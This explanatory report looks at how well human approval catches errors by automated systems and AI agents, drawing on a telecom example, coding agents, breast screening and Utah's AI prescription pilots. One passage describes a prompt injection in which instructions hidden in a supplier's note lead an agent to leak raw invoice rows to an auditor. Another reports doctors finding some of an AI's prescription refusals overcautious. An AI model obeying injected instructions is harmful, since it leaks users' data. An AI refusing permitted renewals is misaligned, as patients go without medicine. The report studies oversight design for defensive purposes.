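With a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees all 125 actions, but only about 35 when the reviewer sees 64% of the 125. Each harmless action uses up some of the reviewer's attention, leaving less for dangerous ones later in the queue. But if the software sends too few actions for review, it lets more dangerous ones run unreviewed, so the safest share to send is somewhere between none and all.

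Turan acknowledges that much of this follows from the assumptions. If a reviewer gets steadily worse, extra work has to do some harm. The simulated reviewer starts the day perfect and never takes a break or recovers. Anthropic's testers began at around 17% and fell to about 5%, which gives some support for a decline but none for the numbers in the formula. Turan proposes a study of real reviewers to measure the curve.

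The 125 actions are also an unusual sample. Two thirds were dangerous, whereas most of a coding agent's commands are routine. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. The cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Other studies avoid this problem by planting clear errors, but at a real approval step two careful engineers may disagree about whether a proposal is a mistake.

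The result also depends on how well the software sorts the actions. If it picked 64% of them at random for review, then by Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25, about 59% of the danger would get through, compared with about 52% if the reviewer saw everything. Even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, while an action that nobody reviews always runs. Skipping review of the easy cases therefore helps only if the software can identify them, which it couldn't in the earlier example of the 300 mistaken restarts.

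## Can review be designed to work better?

Reviewers may miss errors because of how organisations set up approval as much as because of their own limits. Anthropic's testers clicked through one short prompt after another, whereas the hotline staff in Allegheny County had time, their own evidence and some freedom to disagree, and they noticed many of the faulty scores. An organisation whose reviewers miss errors could therefore try to improve the review before giving up on approval.

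Mitchell and colleagues make this argument about AI agents, saying that companies leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it. Users have to do their own task while following a fast stream of the agent's reasoning and commands, and judge at each prompt what could go wrong. The paper also says that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who only check an agent's work get less practice at doing it, so their skills weaken and they are least prepared at the rare moments when they have to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

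The decline could also reinforce itself. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on them. Tired users tend to approve whatever reads smoothly, so the training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Nobody has yet measured this loop in a working system. The evidence that skills fade is stronger but mostly indirect, since much of it comes from students, people who write essays with AI, and programmers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions.

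Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the developers who build the approval screen and the employers who run the team. Developers can group related actions into one decision, ask for the reviewer's own view first, and watch for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Employers can train reviewers, schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding volume. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these remedies, but other researchers have tested several.

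### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often, and on decisions worth thinking about. A coding agent can ask for approval of its plan instead of every command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, names the coding agent Devin as an example. Users seem to engage more with plans, since they reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts.

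But the agent may not stick to its plan. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Partway through, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Somebody who approved only the plan, or only the last step, would have no way of seeing the problem, because the plan was fine and the last step sends an ordinary file to an approved person.

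Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a unit of work and then show all the changes together. This works for code, which can wait in a separate copy until someone accepts it, but not for mast restarts, because the software can't restart a mast provisionally.

Another way to ask less often is to ask only about risky actions. According to the survey, this was the only published approach with strong results for both usefulness and preventing attacks, but none of the surveyed products had adopted it by May 2026.

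### The reviewer's own judgement first

People who see an answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by hiding it until they have recorded their own view. At the telecom operator, the reviewer would check the error log and the neighbouring masts, enter "frozen radio" or "power fault", and only then see the software's diagnosis. If the two diagnoses differed, the reviewer would look again.

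In laboratory studies of one-off decisions, forcing functions have reduced reliance on wrong advice more dependably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three versions of forcing functions failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

The largest study of working reviewers looked at people checking other people. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hiding the decision with showing it, across 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't.

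Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled fewer women, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Part of the difference in recalls probably comes from the centres themselves, because their first readers also recalled fewer women, and hiding the decision couldn't have affected those readers.

Doctors who work with AI don't clearly do better by judging a case before they see the AI's view. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians assessed written cases. Those who judged the cases first scored 82%, and those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who started with the AI did about nine points better.

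Judging first added one to one and a half minutes to the roughly ten and a half minutes each case otherwise took. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an earlier study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found no extra time. The AI in the physicians' trial was very accurate, so following it was usually the right choice. Judging first should help most when the software is wrong, and average scores from a trial with a good AI can't show that benefit.

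In the same trial, Everett and colleagues suspected that the AI drew on the physicians' answers when it was supposed to analyse the case independently. An operator that wants two separate opinions would also have to hide the reviewer's answer from its software.

A lighter version asks reviewers questions about the proposal. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, another had to say what would change if a step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

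The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group with no questions. Doing both exercises didn't help. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an organisation can't choose between such designs by asking its reviewers which they prefer.

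### The evidence and the way back

Some prompts give reviewers almost no information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and uninformative approval requests contributed to 31. One prompt was a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but such a script can contain any command.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, and half of the requests were unsafe. The first group saw a short description of the action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third saw the user's original instructions and a full log as well. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating the combined effect, such as that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

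| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Instructions, log and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% to 76%, while the time per decision doubled. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The summary sentence saved about five seconds, but its effect on unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

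Reviewers with more evidence also refused more safe requests. If these rates held for the telecom operator, the best screen would stop about four more of the day's 12 wrong repairs than the worst, but it would also block about 70 more correct ones. The real number of extra correct repairs blocked would probably be lower, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

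More information helps only if people can use it with little effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A chart of the power supply next to the proposed restart would be easy to check, but 40 pages of error log wouldn't.

Showing reviewers how to undo an action should help them decide where to spend their time, as long as the information is right. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this. Before the Rogers outage, a screen might have listed a command to restore the routing filter, but it would also have had to warn that engineers could lose the access required to run it.

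### Planted test cases

Airports test baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. This measures the catch rate. It also means screeners see threats more often, which helps because people are worse at spotting things they almost never see.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats get through.

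A screener's score is unreliable until they have seen enough images. The airport needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison, and an average of 214 to reach the reliability that experts recommend for scores that affect someone's job. Scores also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

At the telecom operator, each reviewer checks about 67 proposals in an eight-hour shift. Adding 3% more proposals as fakes would give each reviewer two a day, which would take 12 minutes to check. The operator would have a rough score for each reviewer after about ten weeks and a dependable one after five months. Reviewers would also see wrong proposals about four times as often as they do now. The system would have to make sure that an approved fake never runs. This method wouldn't work for routing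 filters, because engineers change them so rarely that 100 tests could take years.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted tests are also a form of workplace surveillance. They would use a missed test to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Some airports penalise low scores, which gives screeners a reason to stop every doubtful bag. An operator that scores its reviewers should therefore count the correct repairs they refuse as well as the tests they miss.

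### Rotation and limits on load

European rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before they take a ten-minute break or change tasks. If the telecom operator adopted this limit and used breaks rather than changes of task, it would need nine people to keep six working at a time. But the limit doesn't come from research on baggage screening, and tests on working screeners give it little support.

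*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month trial in which 22 baggage screeners worked for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of planted images. Detection fell over time only when bags came quickly, because screeners sped up. The longer sessions may have worked partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired.

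*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of 1,482 screeners, did find a small decline within the 20 minutes, and a steeper one under heavy load. Screeners also caught more in a quiet room than at the checkpoint. In both studies, differences between individual screeners mattered more than time on the task.

Mammogram readers maintained their performance even longer. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 readers through the mammograms of more than a million women. The readers, who set their own pace, found cancers at the same rate over 200 cases in a row. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, which meant fewer false alarms. It rose again after a break.

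These results don't fit the steady decline that Turan assumed. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they were clicking through mostly trivial prompts. The mammogram readers were experts doing a demanding task. Fatigue may depend more on the kind of work than on the number of decisions.

Long hours still do harm. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of 2.9 million examinations that linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major errors. For the telecom operator, this is a reason to limit proposals per hour and shift length rather than set a fixed break every 20 minutes. A limit of ten proposals an hour would leave reviewers the six minutes each check needs.

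### Refusals and silence

Reviewers' freedom to refuse depends on what they gain by approving as well as on whether they are punished for refusing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval. For example, an engineer with a target for how quickly masts return to service has a reason to accept every restart.

This is an opinion rather than a test result, although hotline staff in Allegheny County, who weren't expected to follow every score, often overruled the program. Dropping a clearance target takes none of the reviewers' time, but they may work more slowly without one.

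A rule that unanswered proposals do not run takes no reviewer time. If unanswered proposals run, an overloaded team appears to be keeping up. If they wait, managers can see from the backlog that they need more reviewers or fewer proposals. But a visible backlog also puts pressure on reviewers to clear it by approving proposals without reading them.

The closest test of this rule used software instead of people as the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that blocks an action if it breaks the user's instructions or if there is too little evidence to tell whether it does. For one agent, the monitor cut the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

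### The added load

Most of these remedies add work for reviewers who failed partly because they were overloaded. The table shows what each would cost the telecom operator.

| Remedy | Most realistic test so far | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, larger decisions | Records of programmers at work | Saves time |
| Own judgement first | Working mammogram readers, but checking colleagues | About two minutes per proposal |
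| More evidence on screen | Volunteers in an experiment | Up to double per proposal |
| Planted tests | Working airport screeners | About 3% more proposals |
| A ten-minute break every 20 minutes | Working airport screeners | Half as many staff again |
| Refusal without penalty | None | Possibly slower reviews |
| Silence counts as no | Software only | Longer outages |

An engineer needs about eight minutes to diagnose a mast unaided, so asking for an independent diagnosis would create six hours and 40 minutes of work every hour, more than the six reviewers could handle. Users who find approval too much work may also switch it off, as happened in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files.

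Mitchell and colleagues answer, correctly, that breaks, rotation and planted tests don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement, but somebody still has to cover for a reviewer who is resting. A better answer is to first cut the number of decisions that need review. If the operator sent its reviewers only the 60 repairs a day for which the software reports the lowest confidence, 12 minutes on each would take 12 working hours in total, instead of the 120 they need now.

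The other 1,140 repairs would then run without approval, including five of the day's 12 wrong ones. Reviewing them at six minutes each would cost $11,400 a day. At $200 for each wrong restart, catching all five would prevent only $1,000 of harm, so no redesign could make those reviews worth their cost.

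## How much evidence justifies letting a system act without approval?

The telecom operator could justify ending review of its 1,140 routine repairs because engineers had already checked enough proposals to estimate the error rate at about 1%. An operator with new software has no such record and must decide how many decisions people should check before the software acts alone.

### From running unseen to acting alone

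Organisations usually hand over control in stages. For the repair software, the stages would be:

| Stage | What the software does | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records what it would have done | Diagnose and repair every fault without seeing the software's answer |
| Suggestion | Shows its diagnosis | Choose the repair and carry it out |
| Approval | Prepares the repair and waits | Accept or reject each repair |
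| Later review | Makes the repair | Check every repair afterwards |
| Sampled checks | Makes the repair | Check a small share of repairs afterwards |

The human leaves the loop between approval and later review, when repairs start to run without a yes.

Shadow running gives the cleanest comparison because the engineers haven't seen the software's answer and can't be influenced by it. When an engineer and the software disagree, the operator can send a technician to find out which was right. Because the software doesn't act at this stage, it can't cause an outage, but the operator also doesn't learn what happens when it does act. For example, a restart might push a mast's traffic onto neighbouring masts and overload them, and a log of unexecuted repairs wouldn't show this.

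At the approval stage, the reviewer sees the software's answer first and may accept it out of automation bias, so an accepted proposal is weaker evidence than a matching diagnosis from an engineer who worked alone. An operator that skips shadow running therefore loses its best chance to measure the error rate.

Reviewing the software's actions afterwards shows their real consequences, and it suits decisions that people can still correct a few days later. Checking only a sample takes little work but is slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of decisions are wrong and people check 50 a month, they have only a 40% chance of seeing a mistake in a given month, even if they recognise every mistake in the sample.

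### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing AI that prescribes medicine, using approval, later review and checks on a sample of decisions. US laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree not to enforce certain state rules against a company while the company tests a product. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

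The first of these companies, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks a national record of prescriptions and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

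Legion's AI also handles only renewals, for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla's AI writes new prescriptions as well, but only for eight topical acne medicines. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A fact sheet from the same office gives Legion's terms. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe Nolla's terms.

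| Company | Doctors approve beforehand | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors then check | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

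A hard stop is a reason a patient doesn't qualify for the drug and should go straight to a doctor. Supervision of Nolla loosens after 100 patients and again after 500, if Nolla meets the required conditions and the state agrees.

Accounts differ on how Doctronic's 250 cases are counted. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class alone. The agreement instead counts the first 250 patients across all drugs, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the same count. The drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

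Doctronic was still at the approval stage about seven months into the pilot, according to the latest account of its progress, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare also reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in the next phase, but the agreement requires them to review every case for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing.

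### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, asked officials to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision, because a doctor may have to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. Without one, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

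Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also offered to show the Board the pilot's data and consult it on future proposals.

This reply is convincing for the approval stage, but that stage is meant to end, and the Board's objection is strongest after it does. The state's better argument is about how refills are handled without AI. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) noted that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's permission. If the AI asks more questions than those doctors do, it might be safer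 than the process it replaces, even if it is less careful than the Board wants.

Doctors outside the Board have also pressed for limits. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to push for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. Nolla met the Board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee its prescription reviews. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah has also recruited outside evaluators.

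### What an agreement rate measures

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 18% of cases, the two chose compatible treatments for different diagnoses. That can be harmless, since a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for several different infections, but a matching plan doesn't show that the AI identified the illness correctly. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

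Results from the pilot's first five months were lower. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor accepted 97% of the recommendations.

The 97% favors the AI because the second doctor reviewed only the disputed renewals and might have questioned some that the first doctor accepted. But the 91% may be too low, since the second doctor accepted about two thirds of the disputed renewals, and a request for more information doesn't mean the AI was wrong.

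The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of those refusals and considered the rest too cautious. An unnecessary refusal takes up the patient's time and may lead to a missed dose, while a wrong renewal can injure them, so an organisation should count the two kinds of mistake separately rather than combine them in one agreement rate.

The State of Utah told the Board in its *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree, but it doesn't measure correctness. Two doctors and an AI may all approve a blood pressure drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing because none of them has seen a recent blood test, and the mistake would show up only in the patient's later health.

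If careful doctors disagree about one renewal in ten, Legion can reach the required 98% agreement only if its cases are easier or its reviewers defer to the AI. Its cases may well be easier, since it renews a narrow range of drugs and refers patients with signs of mania or suicidal thoughts to a clinician. But if reviewers agree with the AI far more often than two independent doctors agree with each other, the state should check whether the reviewers are reading the cases. It could have some doctors judge cases without seeing the AI's answer, or plant a few wrong renewals.

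The early safety record is encouraging but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic analysed the disagreements itself and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. At that three-month point, the state had no strong evidence that patients benefited, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

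### What 250 clean cases can rule out

Suppose doctors review 250 of a system's prescription renewals and find no errors. If the system's error rate is *e* and errors occur independently, the chance of 250 correct decisions is (1 − *e*)²⁵⁰. At an error rate of 1.2%, that chance is about 5%, so the review rules out error rates above 1.2% with 95% confidence. A system that gets one decision in 100 wrong would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in 250 decisions.

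A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* cases without an error, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. When errors do occur, the calculation is more complicated but works the same way. The table counts every disagreement as a mistake by the AI.

| Result of the review | Highest error rate it leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3.0% |
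| No errors in 250 cases | 1.2% |
| 4 errors in 250 cases | 3.6% |
| No errors in 1,000 cases | 0.3% |
| 9 errors in 1,000 cases | 1.6% |
| No errors in 30,000 cases | 0.01% |

Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases to exceed 98% agreement, and at most nine in 1,000 to exceed 99%. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, 120 times as many cases as Utah's approval stage covers. The telecom software proposes about 30,000 repairs in 25 days.

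Chance also strongly affects the result of a 250-case test. An AI that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would pass Legion's first test about one time in eight, and one they would disagree with 1% of the time would fail about one time in nine. If a company that fails can keep trying with 250 new cases, a poor system will eventually pass, so the state should also count failed attempts.

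Testing the AI on the next 1,000 cases corrects most of these mistakes. An AI with a 3% disagreement rate would average 30 disagreements in 1,000 cases and have almost no chance of staying below ten. But pharmacies would have received all 1,000 prescriptions by the time the test was complete.

Nolla's rule that the AI must miss no hard stops is less strict than it sounds, because a perfect score is reassuring only if many patients had a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients had one, an AI that misses a quarter of hard stops on average could still catch all ten by chance.

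All these limits assume that reviewers recognise every mistake. If they catch only some, the plausible error rate is the figure in the table divided by the share they catch. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, and at that rate a clean run of 250 is consistent with an error rate as high as about 9%. Doctors reading a renewal probably catch more than people clicking through coding prompts, but even if they caught half, the limit would double to 2.4%. Utah's benchmarks for Doctronic include agreement rates and the share of patients who ask for a human, but not a catch rate.

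### How the evidence needed depends on the harm

An operator can decide whether to stop reviewing without knowing the true error rate, because the mistakes its reviewers miss will happen either way. Removing approval adds only the mistakes they would have caught, so the operator has to judge whether preventing those is worth the effort of reviewing.

Suppose reviewers check *n* cases and have no reason to reject any. By the rule of three, they would stop at most about 3 ÷ *n* of future proposals. Ignoring delay, the break-even rule then puts the number of clean cases needed at about

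*n* = 3 × harm from a mistake ÷ cost of a review.

For a mast restart, with $200 of harm from a mistake and a $10 review, 60 clean cases are enough, and the operator would collect them in just over an hour. If a wrongly renewed drug did $100,000 of harm on average and a review cost $10, 30,000 clean cases would be needed. Nolla's acne creams mostly risk redness, dryness and peeling, so its approval stage can reasonably be shorter than Doctronic's.

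The formula also shows when a track record can't provide enough evidence. If a wrong change to a routing filter would do $50 million of harm and a careful review costs $250, the operator needs 600,000 clean changes. At ten changes a week, that would take more than 1,100 years.

But a clean record can also come from reviewers who approve actions without reading them. The formula then correctly shows that these reviewers add little, even though the software may still be making many mistakes. An organisation has to measure the catch rate before it treats a clean record as evidence that the software is safe.

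Companies also have a commercial reason to accept less evidence. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal at its launch, which is less than a few minutes of a doctor's time would normally cost, so having doctors review every renewal can only be temporary at that price.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Utah's pilots compare AI with doctors' judgement, but a randomised trial can compare patients' outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk; most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

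Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to the medical news site ecancer.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that the readers missed. This measure doesn't depend on whether the radiologist agreed with the AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. A trial that uses this measure has to be large because interval cancers are rare, with fewer than 100 among 53,000 women.

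Doctronic's patients choose to use it, and they may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than other people who need a refill. If they do well, those differences may be the reason. The Swedish trial also avoided this problem, because random assignment made its two groups similar.

Despite all this evidence, the change in supervision was modest. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI only removed the second reading for most women. The trial doesn't show that screening would be safe without any radiologist, which would be closer to Utah's later stages. Utah plans to take the doctor out of most individual decisions after reviewing 1,250 patients' cases for Doctronic and 500 for Nolla.

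The comparison is not entirely fair to Utah. A missed cancer is far worse than an unsuitable acne cream. The trial also took nearly five years from its first patient to its full results, and a software company may replace its model many times in that period. A result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

Utah could still run a smaller trial that randomly assigns patients who need a refill to the AI or to their usual clinic, then compares missed doses and hospital visits. This would also show whether the AI helps people who would otherwise run out of medicine, a benefit that counting agreement can't measure. The state's slides list clinical trials among four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI.

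### Why a good record on one kind of case doesn't carry over

The 99.2% agreement in urgent care was a poor predictor of the 91% in the pilot. The two figures come from different tasks and different measures, so the drop doesn't show that the AI got worse. Urgent care mostly concerns a new complaint that the patient can describe, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription, which the patient may not know.

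According to the state's May memo, Doctronic's AI normally sees a record of which drugs a patient has received, but not the clinical record with blood tests, blood pressure readings and doctors' notes. A patient on an antidepressant may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. The memo concludes that this missing history matters most in long-term illness, and that emergency prescribing is not an equivalent case. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their clinical records but not require it, partly because many people in Utah have no regular doctor.

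Even within the pilot, 250 patients are a small sample for 190 drugs. If one patient in 100 takes a particular blood thinner, only two or three of the first 250 will be taking it. Three cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of more than 60% for that drug, even if the overall record looks excellent.

The state has responded by setting rules for particular drugs. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding and recent or planned surgery, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any question. Patients would get a first supply of 30 days and have to see a doctor at about day 90. These rules are based on what doctors know about each drug, so they don't require thousands of past cases.

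Changing the software also makes its past record weaker evidence. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which doctors found it overcautious. The tuned AI would renew prescriptions that the current version refuses. Doctors' 91% agreement does not include any of those renewals, so the company should start a new count for them.

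Testing the AI on honest patients also shows little about how it handles people who try to deceive it. Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, although the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and blocked controlled drugs.

A record also does not cover drugs that a company adds later. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. But 1,250 reviewed renewals of tablets would be weak evidence about injections, which have different side effects and doses that often rise over time.

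Doctors qualify after seeing a limited number of patients, and people then trust them to treat conditions they have rarely met. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts want AI to meet standards like those for doctors. But examiners know from long experience how a doctor's skill on one kind of case relates to their skill on others, and they have no comparable experience with AI. An AI can also do well on hard cases and fail on ones a student would find easy.

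The telecom operator should therefore keep a separate count for each type of repair, and start a new count when it installs a new model of radio unit or a major software update. Ten thousand successful restarts would be weak evidence that the software can safely change a routing filter, just as the successful early steps of the Rogers upgrade were weak evidence that removing a filter was safe.

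## What takes the approver's place?

Once the telecom operator lets its software restart masts without approval, no reviewer will stop a wrong restart before it runs. The operator still needs to prevent mistakes, notice the ones that happen and limit the damage. It can choose among six controls for this.

| Control | How the telecom operator might use it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
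| Fixed limit | At most five restarts per district per hour | Large or repeated mistakes | A wrong action within the limit |
| Automatic checker | A second program blocks a restart if the power supply looks faulty | Kinds of danger its designers foresaw | Dangers that don't show in the data it receives |
| Gradual rollout | New software goes to 3 masts, then 30, then 300 | Faults that appear early | Slow or rare faults |
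| Rollback | The old settings return if calls start to drop | Mistakes that trigger an alarm | Harm that nobody can undo |
| Sampled audit | Engineers re-examine 50 random repairs a month | Recurring mistakes that trigger no alarm | Rare mistakes, and anything urgent |
| Stop control | An engineer switches the software off | Trouble that a person notices in time | Trouble that is too fast or hidden |

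A fixed limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but it also blocks correct actions. In a storm, a cap of five restarts an hour would leave many masts waiting, so the operator would need a higher cap for emergencies. For coding agents, the strictest limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can't reach anything important. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and it notes that tasks that need the internet break the isolation.

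How well a gradual rollout catches faults depends on which cases come first. Suppose an update crashes one model of radio unit, found on a tenth of the masts. Three masts chosen at random have a 27% chance of including that model, and 30 masts have a 96% chance. Engineers would do better to start with one mast of each model. They also need to wait long enough between steps, because a one-day trial will miss a fault that takes two weeks to fill a unit's memory.

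Rollback limits the harm only after a person or an alarm detects the problem. If a wrong setting costs $1 a minute, an alarm sounds after ten minutes and the old setting is restored two minutes later, the mistake costs $12. If the first sign is a customer's complaint eight hours later, it costs about $480. Rollback also requires access to the equipment, and the Rogers engineers lost that access.

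A sampled audit can't stop a mistake in time, but it can reveal that some restarts bring a mast back without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor has to judge each case on independent evidence to avoid automation bias. A stop control needs a person with the authority to use it and a safe state for the system to stop in. If an engineer switches off the repair software, broken masts stay broken until someone repairs them by hand.

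Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a checker misses 10% of wrong repairs and alarms miss 10% of those that get through, only 1% escape both, provided that the two kinds of miss are unrelated. Often they are related. For example, Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of the commands its checker missed than of the ones it blocked. A power reading from the mast could add much more than a second program that reads the same error log as the first.

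### Google's cooling system

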